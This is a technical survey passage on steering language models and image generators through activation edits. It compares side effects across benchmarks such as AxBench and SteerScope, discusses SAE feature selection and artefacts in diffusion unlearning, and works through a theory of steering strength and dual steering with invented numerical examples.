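LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. LoReFT learns an edit to a few dimensions of the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. In the prompting method, another language model writes a prompt instructing the original model to include the concept.

The last column supports the earlier finding that a direction that detects a concept well may steer it badly. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering them. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept didn't improve steering.

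A low overall score is hard to interpret because an edit that does nothing and an edit that turns every answer into gibberish both score 0. The edit that does nothing scores 0 because an unsteered answer usually has a concept rating of 0. Two methods can also have the same respectable average but do very different amounts of damage, as in this invented example with ten answers each.

| | Method A | Method B |
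|---|---|---|
| Ratings for five answers (*C*, *I*, *F*) | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Ratings for the other five | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Average overall score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average concept rating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average relevance rating | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average fluency rating | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Method A leaves half the answers unchanged, and method B ruins half of them. A user could retry with method A but would have to check every answer from method B.

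Even the separate ratings cover only a few kinds of damage. The judge is told to rate relevance by whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how informative it is, so a fluent answer full of false facts about Montgomery could receive full marks. The benchmark also doesn't test whether steering one concept changes an unrelated one, so a baseball vector could make the model more sycophantic without affecting the vector's score.

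### Eleven measures of damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study. It uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models, with the same kind of concept list. Eight methods, such as difference of means, use a direction or feature that wasn't optimised for steering. Nine others learn an edit for each concept, and two use a shared network that produces an edit from a description of the concept. The last four, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, don't edit activations.

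The target measure is AxBench's concept rating. Eleven other measures look for side effects.

| Measure | What it tests | Concepts steered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction relevance | Staying on the topic of the request, as rated by the judge | 500 |
| Fluency | Quality of the language, as rated by the judge | 500 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, with multiple-choice questions | 500 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a common falsehood | 500 |
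| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when a question lacks the information to answer it | 500 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the question gives enough information | 500 |
| SuperGLUE | Language understanding, over eight tasks | 50 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems at the easiest level | 50 |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 50 |
| JailbreakBench, attack success | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer | 50 |
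| JailbreakBench, false refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | 50 |

To combine these, the team converts each result into a loss relative to the unsteered model:

loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale.

The sign is reversed for bias, attack success and false refusal, where a lower number is better. The range is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for everything else. A drop in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 is therefore a loss of 0.4 / 2 = 0.20, and a drop in MMLU accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54 is a loss of 0.06. A negative loss means steering improved the result. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

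For most methods, the team repeated these measurements at up to 14 strengths and plotted the composite against the concept rating. The two generally rose together, for reasons covered in the section on strong steering. Methods that learn their edit usually lost less general ability for the same effect than those that don't. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training provides feedback about the model's behaviour, whereas a difference of means does not constrain how the edit affects the output.

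A-PSR, the strongest activation method, learns to imitate the effect of a steering prompt by editing every layer and adjusting the edit's strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

### Why prompting stays ahead

A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues counted all eleven side effects, every activation-steering setting that made the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt did also caused more damage. A user still has a reason to steer if they need the higher concept ratings that A-PSR can reach, or need to adjust the strength gradually.

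Results for 50 text concepts in the larger model show where steering reduces general ability. The numbers are changes on the judge's scale of 0 to 2, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
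| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| S-PSR (A-PSR at one layer) | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer (shared network) | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

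A-PSR had the best overall gain, but it reduced relevance five times as much as the prompt written for each concept. The fixed prompt had nearly the same overall gain as the prompt written for each concept, but reduced relevance about 13 times as much. Some of that loss comes from the model following the fixed prompt's instruction to include the concept even if the result doesn't make sense. Prompting can have large side effects too, and they depend heavily on the wording.

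Four methods produced nearly the same concept gain, between 1.22 and 1.25, but their losses of relevance ranged from 0.33 for S-PSR to 0.91 for ReFT-r1. A better edit can therefore avoid a good part of the damage while expressing the concept about as strongly.

The random control is the difference in means between two random groups of examples, a harder test than the random directions used for the 67 behaviours. It did almost no harm, so the damage from ordinary steering vectors probably isn't damage that any small edit would cause. But in AxBench, the length of an edit depends on how strongly examples activate its direction. If SteerScope follows the same rule, its random edits may have been shorter than its ordinary ones, which would explain part of the difference.

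Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights to check whether the result depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. When all weightings were equally likely, 99.83% of draws for the smaller model and 99.92% for the larger had no other method that dominated the prompt. These figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1% when the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, so a user who cares about only one or two side effects may find a method that beats prompting on them. The percentages don't account for measurement error, such as the variation from retraining a method with a different random seed.

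Prompting may also have an advantage because a model can follow an instruction to mention baseball when it writes an essay and ignore it when it answers a multiple-choice question, while most steering vectors act on every token whatever the task. Comparing the two methods is fair for users, who care about the result, but it doesn't show that the prompt changes the model's internal representation of baseball more selectively than a vector does.

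The evidence comes from two fairly small models of one family. For methods that use a single layer, the team edited layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger. Differences between the models could therefore come from their size or from the relative depth of the edit. The judge is another source of error. Yang and colleagues cite a check in which five people rated 30 steered texts, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58. This is about as good as the agreement among the five people (0.57), but neither figure is high.

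### Damage in other languages, and gains at low strength

Tests in English can underestimate the side effects of steering in other languages. Yang and colleagues applied the same methods to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, difference-of-means steering raised the concept rating by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. Checking only the concept rating in the other languages would miss this difference. Of the 13 methods with a substantial effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more.

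At low strengths, some edits improved off-target scores. Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the edits for MMLU in the smaller model, and some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. They conclude that the improvements reflect a link between the steered concept and the tested ability, since a general benefit of small disturbances should not depend on their direction.

That conclusion needs more support. A gain that was only noise would also tend to disappear in a second run with the edit reversed, so the cases where a gain became a loss are more informative. The MMLU score is also an average over 500 concepts, and it's unlikely that most of them have a meaningful connection with exam questions. The vectors may instead share a component, perhaps a difference in style between the example answers with and without the concept. Steering with the average of all 500 vectors would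 test this.

A steering vector for baseball that also raises exam scores is not perfectly selective, because an improvement is still an off-target effect. SteerScope's composite measures harm, so it gives such a vector a better score, whereas a measure of selectivity would penalize the change.

### Which behaviours suffer most

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) studied how the loss of general ability varies with the kind of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. They compared the results with those from prompting the same model and a version of GPT-4 with "You are [a persona]". Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, relevance and coherence.

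Average relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 for both prompted models. Steered answers often showed the target behaviour instead of answering the question, repeated themselves or jumped between unrelated statements.

These averages may overstate how much steering harms a model's output at a well-chosen strength, because they may include the strongest edits. Relevance and coherence fell steadily towards zero as strength increased from 1 to 20, and Bas and Novak report the averages "across all trials" without saying which strengths they include. Comparing relevance at the strength where each trait score peaked would give a fairer figure.

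The trait scores differed greatly between categories.

| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the table, steering was least successful at producing the target for public figures, followed by persona archetypes. The table doesn't measure how much steering damaged the answers, and the paper doesn't break down the averages of 44.0 and 49.3 by category. But when Bas and Novak tested different steering strengths, they found that answer quality began to fall early for public figures.

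They explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their view, a vector can make a model more anxious or agreeable, but it can't supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie convincingly. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate knowledge as the cause. The category that includes the pirate also did poorly, even though playing a pirate depends more on vocabulary than on biographical facts. All the edits used one layer, so some behaviours might respond better to edits at other layers.

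General damage may also have inflated some of the successes. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points relative to prompting. A model that can no longer follow a conversation will probably state more falsehoods, so a judge could mistake a damaged model for one successfully steered towards hallucination. The same problem affects any target that resembles incompetence. For such targets, a random edit that lowers coherence by the same amount would be a useful control.

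### Choosing SAE features with labelled data

SAE features did badly in both AxBench and SteerScope. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this is partly because of the features' descriptions, which a language model wrote from texts that activate the features. They replaced these descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method calculates how often each feature is active in each post, then looks for a feature that is active in most posts with a given tag and in few others. It drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, the measure from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that estimates whether a feature affects the output. It keeps the best 50 of the remaining pairs of features and tags. They then steered the larger Gemma-2 model with these features at layers 17 and 32 and rated the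 answers as AxBench does.

On several forums, the overall score came close to AxBench's LoRA results of 0.602 and 0.580 in that model. SAE features had scored only 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and prompting remained better.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, many of which have long and awkward descriptions, while the new SAE scores come from simple tags. Prompting scored higher with the simple tags than with AxBench's descriptions, so LoRA might have too. Keeping only the 50 best matches shows that some features steer well, but a user who starts with a particular concept may find no good feature for it. AxBench's second SAE method, which had to find a feature for every concept on the list, gained nothing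 from labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

The study measured side effects only through the judge's ratings of fluency and relevance, and didn't include an exam, a safety test or an unrelated concept. With the new labels, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating but still trailed it on the overall score. The remaining gap must come mostly from relevance and fluency, which suggests that better feature selection solved more of the targeting problem than of the damage problem. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, useful for research but less so in products.

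Their printed examples also include errors in the target rating. With a "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a mistaken 0 on one rating reduces the whole score to 0, just as a real failure would.

### What an average hides

SteerScope's composite has the opposite weakness to the harmonic mean, because ten good results can hide one disastrous one. A composite of 0.12 could mean that all eleven measures fell by 12 points, or that one fell by 100 points, another by 32 and the other nine not at all.

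Gains can also cancel losses. The invented example below compares an edit that weakens the model's general ability with one that makes it refuse more requests.

| Measure | Loss: general damage | Loss: more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction relevance | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fluency | 0.15 | 0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0 |
| MATH | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IFEval | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.05 | 0 |
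| BBQ, both measures | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| False refusal | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Composite** | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both edits lower attack success by ten points and have the same composite score, so they seem to make the model equally safer. But the first edit may simply have made the model too incoherent to give a dangerous answer. The second makes it refuse harmful requests along with a large share of harmless ones.

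SteerScope's real results may show this problem. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each measure and compared the rankings. In the larger model, most of the rankings agreed fairly well, but the ranking by false refusal correlated weakly or negatively with most others. One possible reason is that a badly damaged model produces fewer recognisable refusals, so its false-refusal score improves as its other abilities decline.

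Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence either. A model that guesses on a four-option exam still gets about a quarter of the answers right, so its accuracy can fall from 0.60 to about 0.25 but not much lower. Accuracy on written mathematics problems can fall to zero. The composite is therefore more sensitive to losses in mathematics than in knowledge, and even a model that had lost every ability would score well below 1.

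### Two different questions

SteerScope's composite score averages exams of general ability with measures of specific off-target behaviours (bias, refusal and unsafe answers).

A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other, as with Panickssery and colleagues' exam check and the cross-effect matrix. The guide to Beijing is another example. It scored zero for relevance because it covered the wrong city, but the model could evidently still write a travel guide.

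Each kind of test also helps to interpret the other. The false-refusal score shows that the refusing model in the table lost 20 points in mathematics because it declined to answer, not because it lost ability. An exam score can likewise help to interpret a change in safety. If a vector for humour makes a model give more unsafe answers and also lowers its exam score, humour and safety may be entangled, or the edit may have damaged whatever the model needs to recognise a harmful request.

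To help separate these explanations, the experimenter could strengthen a random edit until it does as much general damage as the humour vector, measured by the exam score, and then count the unsafe answers under each. If the humour vector produced many more, general damage alone could not explain the difference, and a specific link between humour and safety would be more likely.

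## When strong steering damages the whole output

In language models, features that detect a concept well often steer it badly. The same problem occurs in image generators, where the damage is visible. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests SAE methods that try to stop a generator from drawing a particular object, such as a horse.

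### Erasing horses from an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. The network represents the picture as a grid of activation vectors, one for each patch. An SAE can therefore show where in the picture the model is drawing a horse.

The team compared four methods. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the fourth ran on a newer model, SDXL Turbo. SAeUron learns its features without labels, while SAEmnesia and G-SAE tie each concept to one feature.

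All four methods act on features that are more active than average in a patch. G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo method subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from that patch. SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply the feature's value by a negative number between −1 and −30 and replace the original activations with the decoded result. In these SAEs a feature's value is normally zero or positive, so the decoder never received negative values in training.

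Cassano and colleagues compared the edited activations with unedited ones and counted the images with visible artefacts. The last column shows the result of a repair described below.

| Method | Single values outside normal range | Vector lengths outside normal range | Images with artefacts | Images with artefacts after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
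| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Without any edit, 2% of images from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo had artefacts.

A vector's length can leave its normal range even when few of its values do. Suppose a vector has 1,000 values that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its length will almost always be between 29 and 34. Adding 0.6 to every value keeps nearly all of them in their normal range but raises the length to about 37. This may explain the large difference between the two figures for G-SAE.

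The activation figures come from one image per object, with the multiplier set to the middle of each method's range. In practice, each method uses a multiplier chosen for each object, so the shift may be smaller or larger, depending on the object.

A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, counted the artefacts, which were large blobs that break with the surrounding style, nearly blank images and ghostly silhouettes. Its count probably understates the damage. On a subset of 150 images, a majority of 18 human raters found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while Qwen2-VL found them in 39.5%.

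Cassano and colleagues attribute the artefacts to activations outside the normal range. The link is plausible, but the share of abnormal activation lengths doesn't predict the share of damaged images. G-SAE had more than twice as many abnormal lengths as SAEmnesia but slightly fewer artefacts. The distance or direction the activations move may matter more than whether they leave the normal range.

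Another way to test the role of length is to rotate activations towards a concept without changing their length. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports that such methods, with a few additional techniques, steer language models better on several benchmarks. It also points out that earlier work had not properly tested whether keeping the length exactly constant causes the improvement.

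### Keeping the detector and replacing the edit

The repair uses the SAE only to find the object. At each step of generation, it works as follows.

1. Mark every patch in which a feature for the object is more active than average.
2. Mark the neighbouring patches too, since they may also contain traces of the object.
3. Replace the activations of each marked patch with those of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture.

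This method needs no multiplier, and every activation vector it inserts is one that the model has just produced itself.

Image classifiers then checked whether the target object had disappeared and whether other objects and artistic styles were still recognisable. Each cell shows the original edit followed by the repair.

| Method | Target object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
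| SAeUron | 87%, 85% | 86%, 81% | 74%, 87% |
| SAEmnesia | 95%, 91% | 91%, 92% | 88%, 98% |
| G-SAE | 78%, 94% | 96%, 96% | 96%, 96% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 14%, 14% | 86%, 86% | not tested |

The erasure score treats the target as erased whenever the classifier doesn't recognise it, so a grey blob counts as a successfully erased horse. The team's nudity test has the same problem. SAEmnesia reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 743 to 47, but 98% of its edited images had artefacts. On SDXL Turbo, steering left artefacts in 61% of images and removed only 14% of objects.

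The repair keeps the SAE's detector and changes only what happens to the patches the detector marks. The drop in artefacts therefore suggests that most of the damage came from the edit rather than from misidentifying the object. Reconstruction error can't be the main cause, because the repair greatly improved G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo method, which add a direction to the original activations instead of replacing them with a reconstruction.

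The experiment doesn't show whether the feature's direction was wrong or only the size of the edit, because the repair removes both. Cassano and colleagues found that weaker edits left horses partly visible, while stronger ones caused severe artefacts. That edit may have no usable strength for some objects.

Detection is also imperfect. With SAeUron, the repair reduced artefacts from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it made no difference for humans. The team attributes similar variation with SAEmnesia to how well the SAE detects each object. Without the neighbouring patches, the repair erased only 49% of objects with SAeUron's features, so the detector misses some of what helps the model draw an object.

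The repair replaces everything in a patch, including lighting and texture, with another part of the scene, so it also doesn't isolate the concept of a horse within the patch. This works because an object occupies a limited area. A style covers the whole picture, and a trait such as sycophancy has no comparable area to replace.

The generator also keeps its ability to draw the erased object. Adding short adversarial phrases to the prompts reduced the share of objects that stayed erased from 85% to 28% for the repaired version of SAeUron, and from 84% to 34% for the original.

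These four methods failed, but steering image generators with SAE features may still work. *PEAK* (2026) claims to use these features to erase objects, styles and unsafe content while preserving unrelated content and image quality.

### What a simple model predicts

The image experiments compare a few steering strengths but don't explain how the effects change between them. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive these changes for a language model simple enough to analyse mathematically. They make the following assumptions.

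- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The particular words in the context make no difference.
- The model represents each context as an activation vector, and a single linear step turns this vector into token scores. No other layers follow the edit.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.
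- The steering vector is a difference of means.

The effect of steering on a token *z* then depends on one number, *M*(*z*). This is the average log-probability of *z* after the contexts that contain the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. A perfectly trained model's scores equal log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding α times the steering vector adds α*M*(*z*) to the score of *z*. With *p*(*z*) as the original probability, the steered probability is

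*p*_α(*z*) = *p*(*z*) × e^(α*M*(*z*)) / Σ *p*(*z*′) × e^(α*M*(*z*′)).

The sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. As α increases, a token's probability rises while its *M* is above the current average and falls once the average exceeds it. Because the average also rises with α, most tokens peak once, but those with the highest *M* keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens.

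The average probability for the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of other concepts eventually fall. The paper's text describes some of them as returning to their unsteered values, but under its formula they go to zero.

The theory measures general performance by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Lower is better. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

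½ × α² × (average variance of *M* over the model's next-token predictions).

Doubling a weak edit therefore roughly quadruples its cost.

### A dose-response example

Suppose the target is joy, the prompt is "The weather this morning is", and the model has only four possible next words. Their *M* values are 0 for "mild", −1 for "wet", 2 for "lovely" and 3 for "joyful". The starting probabilities are invented, and the other probabilities come from the formula above.

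| Strength α | mild | wet | lovely | joyful | Both joy words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 8.20 |

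Suppose a user wants a joy word at least half the time and will accept a rise in cross-entropy of up to 1.5. The usable steering strengths then run from about 0.85 to 1.5. A strength of 0.5 produces joy words too rarely, and a strength of 2 raises cross-entropy too much.

At a strength of 4, the output has broken down and no longer depends on the weather described in the prompt. Before steering, both joy words are ten times less likely for a prompt about the weather after a flood than for the original prompt about an ordinary morning. At this strength, the model outputs "joyful" 84% of the time for both prompts. At a strength of 1, the joy words have a probability of 12% for the flood prompt and 59% for the original, so the same strength can be useful for one prompt and too weak for another.

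Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their formula that steering necessarily harms general performance. But cross-entropy also rises when an edit does exactly what the experimenter wants. In the example, a perfectly selective edit could raise the probability of the joy words from 0.11 to 0.59 while leaving the ratios of "lovely" to "joyful" and "mild" to "wet" unchanged. Cross-entropy would still rise by 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the actual edit. Most of the increase at this steering strength therefore comes from changing the target concept at all. To separate that increase from damage, experimenters need text or tasks where the target concept shouldn't affect the right answer.

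### How real language models compare

Real transformers have more layers after the edit, and they normalise their activations by rescaling them to a standard size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the experimenter steers every token position, a very strong edit makes the normalised activations depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off instead of rising indefinitely as it does in the simple model.

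The team tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a few million to several billion parameters, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. To build each vector, they averaged activations over 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't.

As steering strength increased, most of the plotted next-token probabilities rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. At a very high strength, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. Steering the final layer made the tokens with the most extreme *M* dominate, but steering earlier layers generally did not.

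For each steering strength, the models wrote 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a judge checked them for the concept. Most of the curves of concept frequency against strength were S-shaped. But at some strengths, punctuation such as a dash or full stop became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept could become more common. The simple model cannot reproduce this failure because it has no later layers that could turn an edit towards joy into repeated dashes.

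Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted shape, with a U around zero steering strength and a plateau at large strengths. The plateau can mislead an experimenter who looks only at strong edits, because damage that hardly increases between two strengths may mean that the output already no longer depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, either because a few tokens dominate it or because it no longer depends on the prompt. The experimenter then searches below that point for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping damage within a fixed limit. Benchmark trade-off curves can help with this choice, but the experimenter still has to check the output itself.

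Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that is obvious in written answers, because a model may still rank the right option first when its longer answers have become repetitive or incoherent. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns more generally that many studies either don't measure how much steering reduces performance or measure it in ways that understate the reduction.

### One direction with four effects

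So far, a stronger edit has meant more of the same concept until the output breaks down, but changing the strength can also change what the edit steers for. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, at each of four lengths, steers a language model for one of four tasks and not for the other three. One of the tasks is to give answers with a negative sentiment.

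In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding both vectors at once steers it toward an unrelated third task. Testing each vector separately would not reveal this.

Hewitt presents these results as evidence against the common ideas that a longer vector in activation space means a stronger version of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. He concludes that researchers should expect a network to respond to edits in complicated ways and should rely on thorough evaluation.

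One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors specifically to produce this behaviour, so they may be unlike the vectors people normally use. He replies that a difference of means or an SAE direction isn't obviously more natural, and that optimised vectors often steer better. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that every direction has one fixed meaning, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning with strength. Finding that out would require testing many vectors not trained to do so.

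The earlier cases suggest that such changes are uncommon at moderate steering strengths. Side effects in the 67-behaviour study were roughly proportional to strength, and Mueller and colleagues could usually predict the joint effect of two SAE features by adding their separate effects. But those studies covered limited sets of concepts, and the strengths in the behaviour study were chosen to keep the text coherent.

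Vectors can also combine in surprising ways when their effects on the model's scores add up exactly. In this invented example, three possible outputs start with equal scores, and the table shows how much each edit adds.

| Edit | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Vector 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Either vector alone gives C a probability of 12%, well behind A or B. Together, they raise it to 58%, making C the most likely output. A third effect therefore doesn't by itself prove that the network processes the two vectors nonlinearly. Measuring whether each of Hewitt's vectors alone makes the third task slightly more likely would help distinguish this explanation from an interaction in later layers.

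An edit's selectivity also depends on its strength. In the weather example, the edit mainly favours "lovely" at a strength of 1.5 and "joyful" at 4, with the same direction and scoring rule. A user who wanted "lovely" and not "joyful" would consider the edit fairly selective at a strength of 1 and a failure at 4.

Selectivity can also fall because the target concept's score has reached its limit. Suppose a judge rates humour and rudeness on a scale where each can rise by at most 2 points. At a strength of 1, steering raises humour by 1.5 points and rudeness by 0.1, a ratio of 15 to 1. At a strength of 2, humour has risen by the full 2 points and rudeness by 0.4, so the ratio is 5 to 1. At a strength of 4, humour can't rise any further but rudeness has risen by 1.6, so the ratio is only 1.25 to 1. An experimenter would therefore call humour selectively steerable after testing only the weakest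 edit, but entangled with rudeness after testing only the strongest.

A conclusion about selectivity therefore needs to state the steering strength at which it holds. For example, the probes in some EEG models collapsed together, but a smaller edit with better-chosen features might have separated the concepts. The tests also have to cover combinations of vectors if the vectors are used together.

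## Whether off-target effects can be removed from a steering vector

When an edit changes an off-target concept at every useful strength, it may be impossible to change the target alone in that model, or the experimenter may have chosen a poor vector. Finding an edit that changes the target as much but the off-target concept less would show that the vector was the problem. Park and colleagues look for such an edit mathematically at the model's last step, where they can calculate which edit changes the rest of the output least. Two experimental studies try to repair vectors that make chatbots less safe.

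### Splitting the output in two

Park and colleagues divide the possible next words into pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words such as "friend". They then describe the model's output with two distributions. The concept distribution, *P*ᵂ, says how the probability of a pair divides between its male and female word. The off-target distribution, *P*ᶻ, says how much probability each pair and each neutral word gets. Multiplying them gives the probability of a word:

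P(mother) = *P*ᵂ(female) × *P*ᶻ(parent), and P(friend) = *P*ᶻ(friend).

An ideal edit from male to female changes *P*ᵂ and leaves *P*ᶻ as it was.

An invented example shows why ordinary steering falls short of this. In its last step, a language model scores each word by taking the dot product of the word's output vector with the activations. Suppose the output vectors are (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The direction from male to female is then (1, 0), and ordinary steering adds a multiple of it to the activations.

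| Edit | father | mother | friend | Female share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Ideal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ordinary, 1.32 units | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Ordinary, 2.64 units | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 93% |

At 1.32 units, the ordinary edit lowers the score of "father" by 1.32, raises the score of "mother" by the same amount and leaves the score of "friend" unchanged. The probability of "friend" still rises from 0.25 to 0.40. "Father" was so likely at the start that its probability falls by more than that of "mother" rises, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of "friend" rises by the difference. Subtracting the overlap between two directions can't prevent this, since the edit is already perpendicular to the output vector of "friend".

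At twice the strength, "friend" is back at 0.25. An experimenter who tested only that strength would conclude that the edit was perfectly selective.

### What dual steering minimises

The method that Park and colleagues propose, dual steering, adds the probe's direction to a different quantity. Instead of the activations λ, it shifts the average output vector,

φ(λ) = Σ P(*y* | λ) × (output vector of word *y*),

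where the sum runs over all words. In the example, this average starts at (−0.65, 0.25). The ideal edit moves it to (0, 0.25), which is a shift purely along the direction from male to female. The ordinary edit moves it to (0, 0.40), so it drifts towards "friend" as well.

Dual steering has to change the activations by (1.32, −0.70) to produce the ideal result. The second component lowers the score of "friend" just enough to cancel the probability it would otherwise gain. For a female share of 93%, the required change is (2.64, 0), with no correction. The right correction depends on both the strength of the edit and the starting probabilities. Dual steering follows a curved path that differs from prompt to prompt, so it isn't a steering vector in the usual sense.

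The team proves that this path is the best one by a particular standard, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far a new distribution *P* has moved from the original *P*₀, and is zero if they are the same:

*D*(*P*₀ ‖ *P*) = Σ *P*₀(*y*) × log[*P*₀(*y*) / *P*(*y*)].

Consider all the activation vectors that give the probe the same reading, such as 50% female. If one of them has the smallest divergence from the original output, then it lies on the dual steering path. The theorem's second part concerns off-target change alone, and follows from splitting the divergence:

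*D*(*P*₀ ‖ *P*) = *m*₀ × *D*(*P*₀ᵂ ‖ *P*ᵂ) + *D*(*P*₀ᶻ ‖ *P*ᶻ),

where *m*₀ is the total probability of the paired words before the edit. Fixing the probe's reading fixes *P*ᵂ, so the first term is the same for every candidate. The edit with the smallest total must then also have the smallest off-target term. In the example, the first term is 0.336 for both the ideal and the ordinary edit at 50% female. The off-target term is 0 for the ideal edit and 0.050 for the ordinary one.

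Ordinary steering also minimises a divergence, but with the two distributions swapped. The weight on the first term is then the probability of the pairs after the edit, and the edit can reduce this weight by moving probability to neutral words. Park and colleagues attribute the leak towards words like "friend" to this.

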